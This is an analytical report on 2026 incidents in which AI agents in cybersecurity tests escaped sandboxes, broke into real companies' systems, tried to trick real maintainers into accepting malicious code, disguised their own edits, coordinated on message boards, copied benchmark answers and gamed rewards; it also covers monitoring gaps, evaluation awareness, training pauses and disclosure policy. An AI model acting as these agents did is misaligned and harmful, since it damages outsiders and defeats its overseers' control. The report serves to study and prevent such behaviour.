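In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, realised that the task was impossible and tried to end the run. The command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. The agent tried to give up seven more times, but between attempts it gained administrator access to an outsider's machine, changed that machine's settings and read one person's personal information. It raised the possibility that the machine was unrelated to the exercise in only 1% of its reasoning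 passages. The run ended when the token budget ran out.

Anthropic considers this last case less worrying than the others, largely because the model kept trying to stop. That is a reasonable judgement of the model, but the intrusion was serious for the person whose data it read.

### One company name, three labs

OpenAI had a similar incident at Irregular, separate from the one at Hugging Face. Irregular reported it to OpenAI on 29 July. The model was again told in its prompt that there was no internet access, and the fictional target's name again matched a real domain. The model broke into the real website through what appeared to be a basic flaw, then found and used credentials to operate it. At the time of OpenAI's statement, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data.

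OpenAI did not name the model. CyberScoop, a security news site, lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in Irregular's tests, but OpenAI's statement mentions Sol only in connection with AISI.

Meta confirmed a third case in early August. It said in a statement carried by CTV News that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". Mann identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. One of Mann's unnamed sources said the model had also changed the hacked company's internal systems, which Meta's statement does not mention. In a letter dated 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta when and how it first detected the activity.

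These announcements overlap, though they looked like separate break-ins. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in mid-August, traces them to the same test scenario, which was used in the Opus 4.7 runs. Irregular's engineers had chosen a company name they thought was fictional, but their check had missed a little-known real domain. Models from several labs then mistook the real site for the target. One model also visited another site with a similar name and obtained credentials that someone had posted publicly.

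The three labs' models therefore probably attacked the same organisation. The Opus 4.7 transcript supports this, because the agent found user accounts on the site that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. Counting each announcement separately would overstate the number of victims.

Irregular's explanation is incomplete. Irregular attributes all the public disclosures to a single scenario, but Anthropic says each of its three July incidents used a different one. The name clash explains why Opus 4.7 chose that company, but it has nothing to do with the software Mythos 5 published or the company the internal model attacked. The incidents all involved an open internet connection.

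The two companies also describe that connection slightly differently. Anthropic mentions both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Irregular says internet access was "unintentionally made available", but argues that some realistic tests need controlled access. So it is unclear whether somebody set up the network wrongly or the companies had different ideas of what the set-up should be.

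Irregular thinks the incidents show little about any particular model's ability, since the site lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken into it. That seems right for the name clash.

Irregular also explains why nobody noticed sooner. By its count, such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are also full of activity that looks like an attack, because the agent is supposed to attack something. A monitor therefore has to detect that the agent is attacking the wrong target, but most existing tools detect only that an attack is happening.

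### Kimi K3 and the answer key

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also got online during a test, but it didn't attack anyone. Security Affairs' *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* quotes a report by Frontier Security, which ran the test. According to the report, the sandbox blocked most websites but not GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent downloaded the benchmark's public files from GitHub and read the solution.

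The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) describes this as a break-out but also says the model didn't need to hack anything. "Reward hacking" is a better description, because the agent spoiled its own test result and affected outsiders no more than any other download would.

Frontier Security and AISI disagree about who was at fault. Frontier Security told reporters that it had not intentionally enabled internet access. AISI, which publishes the testing software Inspect, called the firm's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring the software, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*.

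### The AISI incident

AISI's own incident happened between 25 and 28 July, while it was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI did 122 runs with seven models. The instructions defined the scope but did not cover what the agents could and could not do on the internet.

Agents took 19 out-of-scope actions across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI warns against reading these as 19 separate incidents, because most came from one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

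That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to trick its maintainer into approving the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. UK AISI said it had never before seen a model aim this kind of deception at real people.

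Agents also helped one another, as agents did on a much larger scale at OpenAI. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind.

Sol's actions were less serious. It used a credential that another lab's agent had left exposed and opened accounts with outside services. It also made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. The set-up did not work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

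People prevented the worst outcomes. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public distrusted it and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that a few actions had limited effects in contained circumstances and that several attempts came close to succeeding.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the out-of-scope activity had begun as early as 25 July. AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August and went public the next day.

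In October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the test in simulation to look more closely at how the model had treated the people it targeted. The model often reasoned that these people were simulated, but its reasons did not hold up. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly.

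The table lists all the reported cases. "Open by mistake" means the agent could reach the internet when the testers had not intended it to.

| Tester | Model | What the prompt said about the internet | What was true | Effect | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Claude Opus 4.6, early version | No access | Open by mistake | Control of an outsider's machine, one person's data read | Anthropic, August 2026 |
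| Irregular | Claude Opus 4.7 | No access | Open by mistake | Real company's user data taken, an account deleted | Anthropic, late July |
| Irregular | Claude Mythos 5 | No access | Open by mistake | Malicious software on 15 systems, one company's database entered | Anthropic, late July |
| Irregular | Anthropic's internal model | No access | Open by mistake | One company's system entered | Anthropic, late July |
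| Irregular | OpenAI model, not named | No access | Open by mistake | Real website entered and operated | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July |
| Irregular | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Not disclosed | Open by mistake | Another company's service entered | Not disclosed |
| Frontier Security | Kimi K3 | Not disclosed | GitHub open by mistake | Answers copied, nobody attacked | Frontier Security, by early August |
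| AISI | Claude Mythos 5 | No rules on how to use it | Open on purpose | 17 actions, including attempts to deceive real people | AISI, 28 July |
| AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol | No rules on how to use it | Open on purpose | Two actions involving outside accounts and services | AISI, after the alert of 28 July |

### How often it happened

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At AISI, Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%), as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. Sol did so in one of its 35 runs (3%). The difference in rates does not show that agents in AISI's test were thousands of times more likely to misbehave.

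The main problem is that the totals count different things. All 122 of AISI's runs had a working internet connection. Anthropic's 141,006 were runs in which Claude could have obtained one, and Anthropic has not said how many actually had an open connection. If one in a thousand did, that would be 141 runs, and the six in which an agent got into a real system would be about 4% of them, not far from Sol's rate at AISI. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but the rate depends heavily on the real figure, which nobody has published.

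The two organisations also counted different things. Anthropic reported runs in which an agent got into a real organisation's systems. AISI counted any out-of-scope action, including failed attempts and account creation. AISI's count would be much lower by Anthropic's standard, since the most serious attempts in AISI's tests failed. Anthropic's count would probably be higher if it included every out-of-scope action.

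The tests differed in other ways too. Anthropic told its agents in the prompts that they had no internet access, which gave them a reason, though a poor one, to think that what they found was simulated. AISI's agents worked on long, difficult ranges, whereas Anthropic's total covers a large and varied collection of tasks. AISI could have people examine its 122 runs closely, while Anthropic had to rely on an automated search that missed an incident.

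The fourth incident also can't simply be included in the calculation, because Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts were in the set it came from. Dividing seven runs by 481 million transcripts gives about one in 69 million, but many of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. Irregular's figure of fewer than one in 10,000 covers several labs' models and only its "advanced simulations", so it measures something different.

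AISI's figures come from a small sample, but they are the most relevant for a tester deciding whether to give a capable agent open internet access during a hard hacking task. Anthropic's and Irregular's figures are more useful for planning a search of old transcripts, because they show how rarely a reviewer should expect to find anything. METR (2026) found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its own evaluations, but did not say how many runs it had checked.

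The comparison between Mythos 5 and Sol at AISI is fairer, because both models were tested in the same exercise. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of runs that went out of scope are wide, at about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and 0.5% to 15% for Sol. If the two models were equally likely to go out of scope and every run were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent, because later agents used what earlier ones had left on the internet, and Sol's only out-of-scope run involved another lab's exposed credential. A single persistent Mythos 5 agent may therefore have raised the count for both models.

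## Why agents went beyond their tasks, and what testers changed

An agent can attack a real system only if it can reach one, but access alone doesn't explain why it attacks. All 122 of AISI's runs had an open internet connection, and the agents stayed within scope in 112 of them. Investigators have found several causes for the runs that went wrong, and most of the incidents had more than one.

Restricting network access was still the quickest fix. All of UK AISI's other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls, and it is now adding them to its cyber ranges. Its staff must also now justify any internet access. Anthropic asks outside testers to block every connection by default except the one to the model, and to verify this before each evaluation. OpenAI has cut its high-risk research off from the internet, except for a controlled service that supplies stored web content. It also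 put separate network controls around the sandbox and around the cluster that hosts it, so that one flaw should not defeat both.

Anthropic also wants testers to have the model try to escape the sandbox before the real evaluation, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This can expose a weak sandbox, but a failed escape attempt doesn't prove that the sandbox is secure. OpenAI had tested its own sandbox before July, but the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about.

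### Tasks with no solution

Before the Hugging Face attack, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one ((93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that the agents judged some tasks impossible, and that this appears to have motivated them to cheat.

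The link may arise partly because agents stop once they solve their task, so those that can't solve it have longer to explore and come across a message board.

Broken tasks had already caused trouble in training. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet exercise that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on online documents and the environment had no internet access. After trying for a long time, the agent attempted to get online through an internal service and failed. The first message-board note, four days later, also concerned a file that an agent needed and couldn't reach.

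At AISI, mistakes in some prompts led agents to believe that they could succeed only by going out of scope. An impossible task makes this behaviour more likely, but AISI also saw it in runs where agents had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle, and AISI is adding similar checks. Solvability is easy to confirm for a capture-the-flag task with a planted flaw. It is much harder for ExploitGym, whose designers don't have a solution to every task, and impossible when the task is to find unknown flaws.

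In those tests, the agent needs an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The model could also learn to give up on tasks that are merely hard, which would make it look less capable than it is. The command for stopping also has to work, as the January incident with Claude Opus 4.6 showed.

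### Long runs and many agents

OpenAI let some of its agents do far more reasoning than its products allow. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. OpenAI also found that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task and often turned to less acceptable methods as time went on.

A longer run is riskier even if the agent's tendencies never change. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of going out of scope in any hour, the chance that it does so at least once is about 1% over ten hours and about 9.5% over 100 hours.

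Running more agents also makes rare behaviour more likely to appear. If one agent in 10,000 would leave a note for others, a test with 20,000 agents has an 86% chance of producing at least one note, which the other agents then only have to find. Anthropic singles out cyber evaluations as unusually risky because they favour persistence and ingenuity in getting round obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times.

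*When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied too much on a judgement made at the start of the test. He thinks that each time the agent gains a new ability, testers should reconsider whether the task should continue. In July, agents gained internet access days before they broke into Hugging Face. Reconsidering the task at that point would have helped, but only if someone had noticed the new access.

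OpenAI is developing training tasks that teach models to stay within their original permissions even after they discover new tools or exposed credentials. Its published plan doesn't include a limit on effort. Such a limit would reduce the risk but also hide some of the ability the tests are supposed to measure.

### Shortcuts rewarded in training

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs for signs of where the behaviour had come from. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test set-up to obtain the original, then copied it. In another, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site had no such setting. The agent gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. Both agents received a reward, which makes a model more likely to repeat that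 kind of behaviour.

OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the internal model, agents probed beyond their limits more often as training went on. This would be expected if the rewards were teaching them to do so. But the model was presumably also becoming more capable, so the trend alone doesn't show how much of the increase came from rewards for cheating.

To test the cause more directly, Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments in which a model could cheat. It then placed the model in simulations that drew on the OpenAI and AISI incidents, where the model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. In other tests, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public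 models misbehaved to the same degree.

This is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can produce the kind of behaviour seen in the summer. It doesn't show how much cheating contributed to the real incidents, because Anthropic concentrated the faulty environments more than ordinary training would. Another AI model also generated all the results of the tested model's actions, so the simulations may have been unconvincing in ways that affected the tested model's behaviour.

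However, faulty environments are common. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of them for cheating, broken tasks or misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repairs. In February, it had rolled back three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model was learning to game its rewards, for example by adding many disclaimers to score well for honesty.

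Mythos 5 came out in June, after both efforts, and still accounted for 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions at AISI. Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about an environment as false alarms. It suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents, and also that its clean-up prevented worse ones. Its experiment makes both plausible but does not establish either.

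Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. OpenAI is expanding its grading of how agents complete tasks, in addition to whether they succeed, and is setting thresholds at which misbehaviour during training requires a response. The blogger thezvi argued in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better safeguards would not be enough without repairs to training, and that "we do not know how to do that". That was a fair judgement in July. Anthropic has since identified one thing to remove, though its own record shows that removing all of it is hard.

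### False beliefs and missing limits

Anthropic had told its agents that they had no internet access, and in July it thought they had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By the end of August, it also suspected motivated reasoning, meaning that the models may have interpreted evidence so that they could keep believing the systems were simulated. Its September replays support that suspicion, since Mythos 5 carried on despite hints that the internet was real.

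Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task, so a mistaken belief about the task doesn't explain the attack. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone sets up the network wrongly, the claim becomes false and gives the agent a reason to doubt that anything it finds is real, but the instruction still applies. Every prompt should also list the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network.

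AISI had set out the scope but had not told its agents to avoid manipulating people. It says such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models with safety training. They are necessary now, at least as a precaution. A direct instruction kept Opus 4.7 off the real site in all of Anthropic's replays, but that was one model in one situation, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face knowing it was off limits. Clear instructions take almost no effort, so testers should always give them, but they can't replace a secure sandbox.

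### Influence between agents

OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool. It believes some of them generalised from this and learned to collaborate when they didn't have the tool. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

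Agents on the message board often treated one another's messages as if they had authority. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because the user had not asked for it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead.

The same deference could make agents act against their own chances of success. Coordinators looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to try experiments that would probably end their runs. One agent, whose reasoning included the line "We should obey collective," had second thoughts about such an experiment but seems to have decided to continue after another agent reminded it of its commitment.

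Agents occasionally restrained one another. One asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulation. But the agent that objected had apparently found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone to use. A few agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and refused to take part.

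OpenAI is now training models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. It has also removed the internal service that hosted the message board from the test environment. That won't be enough if agents can reach any other shared space. Some agents in July exchanged files through outside services, and agents at AISI left messages on a public website.

### Monitoring a run and stopping it

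None of the three organisations had a live monitor on the runs that went wrong. Anthropic mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Monitoring helps only if someone acts on the alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that in June, OpenAI's staff let a run continue after an alert. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on LessWrong, argues that nobody should be able to dismiss it when agents message one another or reach the internet. If a rule had made stopping the default, OpenAI's staff would have found it harder to let the run continue.

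OpenAI now has such a rule. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a system to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

If staff used all the time allowed, about an hour would pass before the pause. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets in five and a half hours, and at that average pace they would have read about 170 in an hour. The new rule would have greatly reduced the damage but not prevented it.

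In Anthropic's internal cyber evaluations, a classifier looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape the environment. When it detects one, the system blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm therefore ruins a run, and false alarms could be common because the agent is supposed to behave like an attacker. Anthropic asks outside testers to give their monitors a description of the test's scope, so the monitors can check whether the agent is attacking the right target.

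Anthropic built a similar classifier for training but changed it to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it. A model that loses its reward whenever a monitor detects cheating may learn either to cheat less or to avoid detection.

### The pauses in training

OpenAI first shut down the model that had led the attack. By 23 July it had reported ending all work that used that family of models, though it found and stopped one more version six days later. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it, then moved the weights into restricted storage.

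OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning was broader and covered its latest models intended for release. The company spent the two weeks strengthening its research systems and having staff attack them to find weaknesses, and it moved people from other work to security and alignment. While its largest planned run was on hold, OpenAI used smaller training runs to study its models' behaviour and check the new safeguards.

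Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It also stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. Most training had resumed by the end of August, although a person still had to review some environments.

These pauses gave the companies time to make repairs before their models became more capable. OpenAI said the delays were costly. It also said it wanted more evidence of alignment before beginning its largest run, but its August accounts don't specify how much would be enough, so outsiders can't tell whether the run began because the models had met a standard or because the company was satisfied with the progress it had made. Anthropic argues that the industry also needs a way to slow down together that outsiders can verify, since a company that pauses alone may worry about falling behind.

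### What the follow-up tests measured

Both companies have since reported large improvements:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym | Rate not given | Under 1% of the earlier rate | System prompt and scaffold |
| OpenAI, ExploitGym honeypot | GPT-5.6 Sol, 48.2% | GPT-6 Astra, 0.0% | The model |
| OpenAI, internal circumvention benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.29% | GPT-6 Astra, 0.00% | The model |
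| Anthropic, weakened sandbox | Claude Mythos 5, 39% | Claude Mythos 5.2, 3.1% | The model |

OpenAI's statement that attacks on infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold is based on the ExploitGym result in the first row. OpenAI compared the sparse instructions it uses for research models with the scaffold and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) from its products. The technical report calls these experiments preliminary and names the product as Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, while the summary names ChatGPT. Neither gives the original attack rate or the number of runs.

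If the original rate was 48%, as in the honeypot test, a 100-fold fall would bring it to 0.48%, and a test with 20,000 agents would still produce nearly 100 that attacked infrastructure. The reduction is still encouraging because OpenAI achieved it without retraining the model. Other testers could use fuller instructions straight away, provided they checked that the instructions didn't also lower the model's hacking scores.

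A honeypot is a decoy that tempts an attacker. OpenAI built its honeypot test after the incident to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. It ran the test without the safeguards that protect its products.

Zero failures don't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so the true rate could plausibly be anything up to about that level. After a hundred clean runs, for example, it could still be about 3%. To be 95% confident that fewer than one agent in 20,000 would misbehave, OpenAI would need about 60,000 clean runs. Its announcement gives the percentages but not the number of runs.

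Still, Astra was less likely than Sol to go out of scope. At Sol's rate, it would have had about a two-in-a-million chance of staying in scope for even 20 runs.

Whether Astra would behave as well elsewhere is much less certain. Sol failed only 0.29% of the time on OpenAI's circumvention benchmark but 48.2% of the time on the honeypot, so a near-perfect result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. OpenAI has also been training its models against the kinds of behaviour seen in July, and Astra may have learned to handle situations like the honeypot without becoming equally careful in others. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended Astra's system card to state that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

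On more ordinary work, the improvement was smaller. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The real difference may be smaller still, because Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, another LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI overstates its evidence and that some of Astra's better behaviour may be a warning sign. That worry is somewhat justified for the flag count, which depends on monitors. It is less justified for the honeypot, which tests whether the model attacks something it shouldn't, unless Astra recognised the decoy.

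In Anthropic's test, the sandbox was deliberately weak, and a model failed if it used credentials or files from outside it. According to Help Net Security's November report on Mythos 5.2, another recent model, Opus 5.5, failed in 3.3% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2 failed in 3.1%, about a twelfth of the rate for Mythos 5. But at 3.1%, a tester who ran 50 independent scenarios would still have about a 79% chance of seeing at least one failure.

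Mythos 5.2 may also have behaved better because it suspected a test. In December, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If the same was true in Anthropic's test, and the model never left the sandbox when it was suspicious, all the failures would have come from the other 4% of scenarios, with a failure rate there of about 78%. This is an extreme case, and considering a possibility is not the same as believing it. But the model's failure rate when it suspects nothing could be much higher than the 3.1% average.

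Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model more careful. In the summer incidents, Claude models attacked real systems partly because they thought the systems were simulated. A model that suspects an alignment test may avoid doing anything wrong, while one that believes it is in a hacking exercise may think its actions can't cause harm. Testers could learn more by comparing runs where a model voices suspicion with runs where it doesn't, and by checking both against its behaviour in real use.

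### Operational failure or misaligned behaviour

On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. A month later, it blamed both its security practices and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. This brought Anthropic much closer to the position of AISI, which accepts that its own choices helped make the behaviour possible but says the behaviour's severity and signs of deception went beyond anything it had anticipated.

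OpenAI has called its agents' behaviour misaligned since its August reports, but it also described the incident as an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. That description understates the chance of a repeat, because impossible tasks, long runs and contact between agents are all likely to recur in large tests. AISI had a smaller version of the same combination within two weeks.

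The strongest argument for the operational reading is that ordinary safeguards might have prevented the harm. Marcus made this point in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, his first response to the attack, which he called a training exercise that "stacked the deck". OpenAI's later work partly supports him. It ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, on some of the July transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. This shows that OpenAI could have stopped the agents, but it doesn't explain why they needed to be stopped. And whatever their original task was, the agents attacked a real company.

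The follow-up tests help separate the two explanations. OpenAI's honeypot test compared two models on the same kind of task, and the rate was 48% for one and zero for the other, so the model matters. Its comparison of system prompts and scaffolds found a 100-fold difference, so the set-up matters too. An operational failure can give an agent the opportunity to do harm, and the agent's training affects whether it does.

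The case for misalignment is strongest at OpenAI, where agents wrote that they were going out of scope and continued. It is weaker for the runs at Irregular, because Anthropic had falsely told the models that they had no internet access. But AISI made no such claim to Mythos 5, and the model still went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, so the false statement can't be the whole explanation for that model's behaviour.

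More replays could settle some of the remaining questions. Testers could return an agent to the point just before it went out of scope, then give it accurate information, a solvable task and a working way to stop. If it still attacked, the fault would lie mainly with the model. Anthropic has done part of this for its own incidents. OpenAI could do the same with the internal model that led the attack, since OpenAI still has the weights.

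To show where in training the behaviour came from, a lab would have to train two otherwise similar models, remove the faulty environments from one and compare them. Nobody has published that experiment, although Anthropic did make a model worse by adding faulty environments. The Decoder reported that METR has called on companies to log incidents like these and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones and how training produced them. At present, the best evidence about motives is what the agents wrote while they worked. Astra's greater control over its written reasoning makes that evidence less dependable, so future investigators will have to rely more on changing an agent's situation and watching what it does.

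## What labs disclose about flaws, results and incidents

Most of what outsiders learn about a hacking test is what the tester chooses to publish. By late 2026 the leading labs had written policies for reporting software flaws, some with deadlines. Their practices for reporting test results were looser, and after the summer's incidents they decided case by case whom to tell and when.

### How a lab reports a flaw

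Coordinated disclosure means telling a software's maintainers about a flaw privately, so that they can fix it before it becomes public. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out roughly these steps:

1. A model finds a possible flaw, and a human security researcher normally confirms that it is real.
2. Anthropic sends the maintainers a private report. It labels the finding as AI-generated and includes a suggested fix where it has one.
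3. A deadline runs from the date of the report. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days.
4. If the maintainers don't reply, Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator, an organisation that helps researchers and maintainers deal with each other.
5. Anthropic makes the flaw public when a fix comes out or the deadline passes, whichever happens first.
6. After a fix, it usually holds back the full technical details for some weeks so that people can install the update.

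OpenAI's dealings with the software company JFrog are an example of the private stages. The internal service that agents took over before the Hugging Face attack ran on Artifactory, a JFrog product. On 6 July 2026, the day after its staff discovered the takeover, OpenAI reported the flaw the agents had used. Agents then escaped through other unknown flaws in the same product. OpenAI reported those too, and helped JFrog reproduce the problems and check the patches.

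The report was made within a day, which is fast, but it covered only the flaw. The more alarming news was that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's research systems, and a policy on reporting flaws in other companies' software doesn't cover such incidents.

### Deadlines for making flaws public

A deadline puts pressure on maintainers who might otherwise leave a flaw unfixed. But if the deadline passes before they have a fix, publishing the flaw helps attackers. The table compares the two labs' policies with that of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days.

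| Organisation | Deadline in late 2026 | Planned deadline | Policy once a fix exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for others | Full details after 45 days, falling to 30 |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 | No change to the publication date |
| OpenAI | None | None | Usually publishes only if the maintainers agree |

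Anthropic and Project Zero both aim for seven days when attackers are already using a flaw.

The shorter deadlines are a response to AI. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. If its researchers can do that, attackers with similar models can find the same flaws before the maintainers fix them. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the same reason and reports that different parties increasingly find the same bugs.

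The argument for a shorter disclosure deadline holds only if the deadline leads to faster fixes. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance each month of finding a certain flaw on their own. A fix that arrives after one month instead of three cuts the chance that they find it first from about 27% (1 − 0.9³) to 10%. But if the maintainers still need three months, publishing the flaw after one month leaves it open to every attacker for the remaining two.

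Software companies raised this problem when Project Zero consulted them. They also warned that maintainers might fix a minor flaw that had a deadline before a serious one that didn't, or stop trying to meet deadlines they thought impossible. Project Zero therefore decided to shorten its deadline in stages.

Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether to wait after a fix before publishing details of the flaw. Project Zero used to allow up to 30 extra days for users to install the fix, but Silvanovich now considers that wait close to useless, since attackers with AI can work out the flaw from the fix almost immediately. GLM-5.3's success with published Firefox fixes supports her view. Anthropic still waits, which keeps the details from attackers who can't do that analysis. The wait seems worth keeping for software that people update slowly, provided nobody treats it as a reason to delay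 the update.

Anthropic gives maintainers less time for the most serious flaws. But Project Zero applies one deadline to everything it reports, because a flaw's severity affects how much harm it can do, not how likely attackers are to find it.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) does not commit to a timetable for disclosing flaws. OpenAI may publish without consent if there is credible evidence of attacks, if the maintainers are unreachable or have not acted diligently, or if the law requires it. It may also do so to protect its own interests. This flexibility helps when a flaw is hard to repair, but users of the software cannot know by what date they will hear about it.

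Anthropic has not always kept to its deadline. Within three weeks of Anthropic launching its public dashboard, VulnCheck counted ten findings that were more than 90 days old and still unpublished, and expected another 168 to reach that age in the following month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some reports of high and critical flaws were overdue, but did not say how many. It gave the maintainers 30 more days and said it would then publish the reports under its new policy, from 1 January 2027.

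Delaying disclosure may well have protected users, because few of the reported flaws have a known patch. But maintainers have less reason to hurry if they expect the deadline to slip. Anthropic has already missed the 90-day deadline, and a 30-day one will be harder to meet, even with the patches and guidance it sends.

The deadline also doesn't start until Anthropic sends a report. By 2 November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of them to maintainers. Maintainers already knew about some of the other 4,147, but Anthropic says on its dashboard that many confirmed flaws remain unreported because of limited capacity. No deadline is running for those flaws, and nobody outside the project is working on a fix.

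Each finding appears on the dashboard in stages. Before the report goes out, outsiders see only a digital fingerprint and a date. They then see how serious the flaw is and, when the disclosure period ends, which software it affects. Project Zero reveals more at the start. According to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it names the supplier and the product soon after reporting a flaw. Users then know that something needs fixing, but attackers also know roughly where to look.

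Some early findings stayed inside Project Glasswing until Anthropic loosened its rules, The Next Web reported in *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

### The PHP leak

In October 2026, news of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use, got out before the fix was released. Security researchers had found the flaws in reviews that used AI, not in tests of a model's hacking ability, but the flaws were handled the same way as those found in such tests.

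An audit had raised one of the two flaws in 2024. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that PHP's security team could not agree on a repair, because each option risked breaking existing software or creating new weaknesses. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported both flaws, and the full danger became clear. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, made the repair its top priority.

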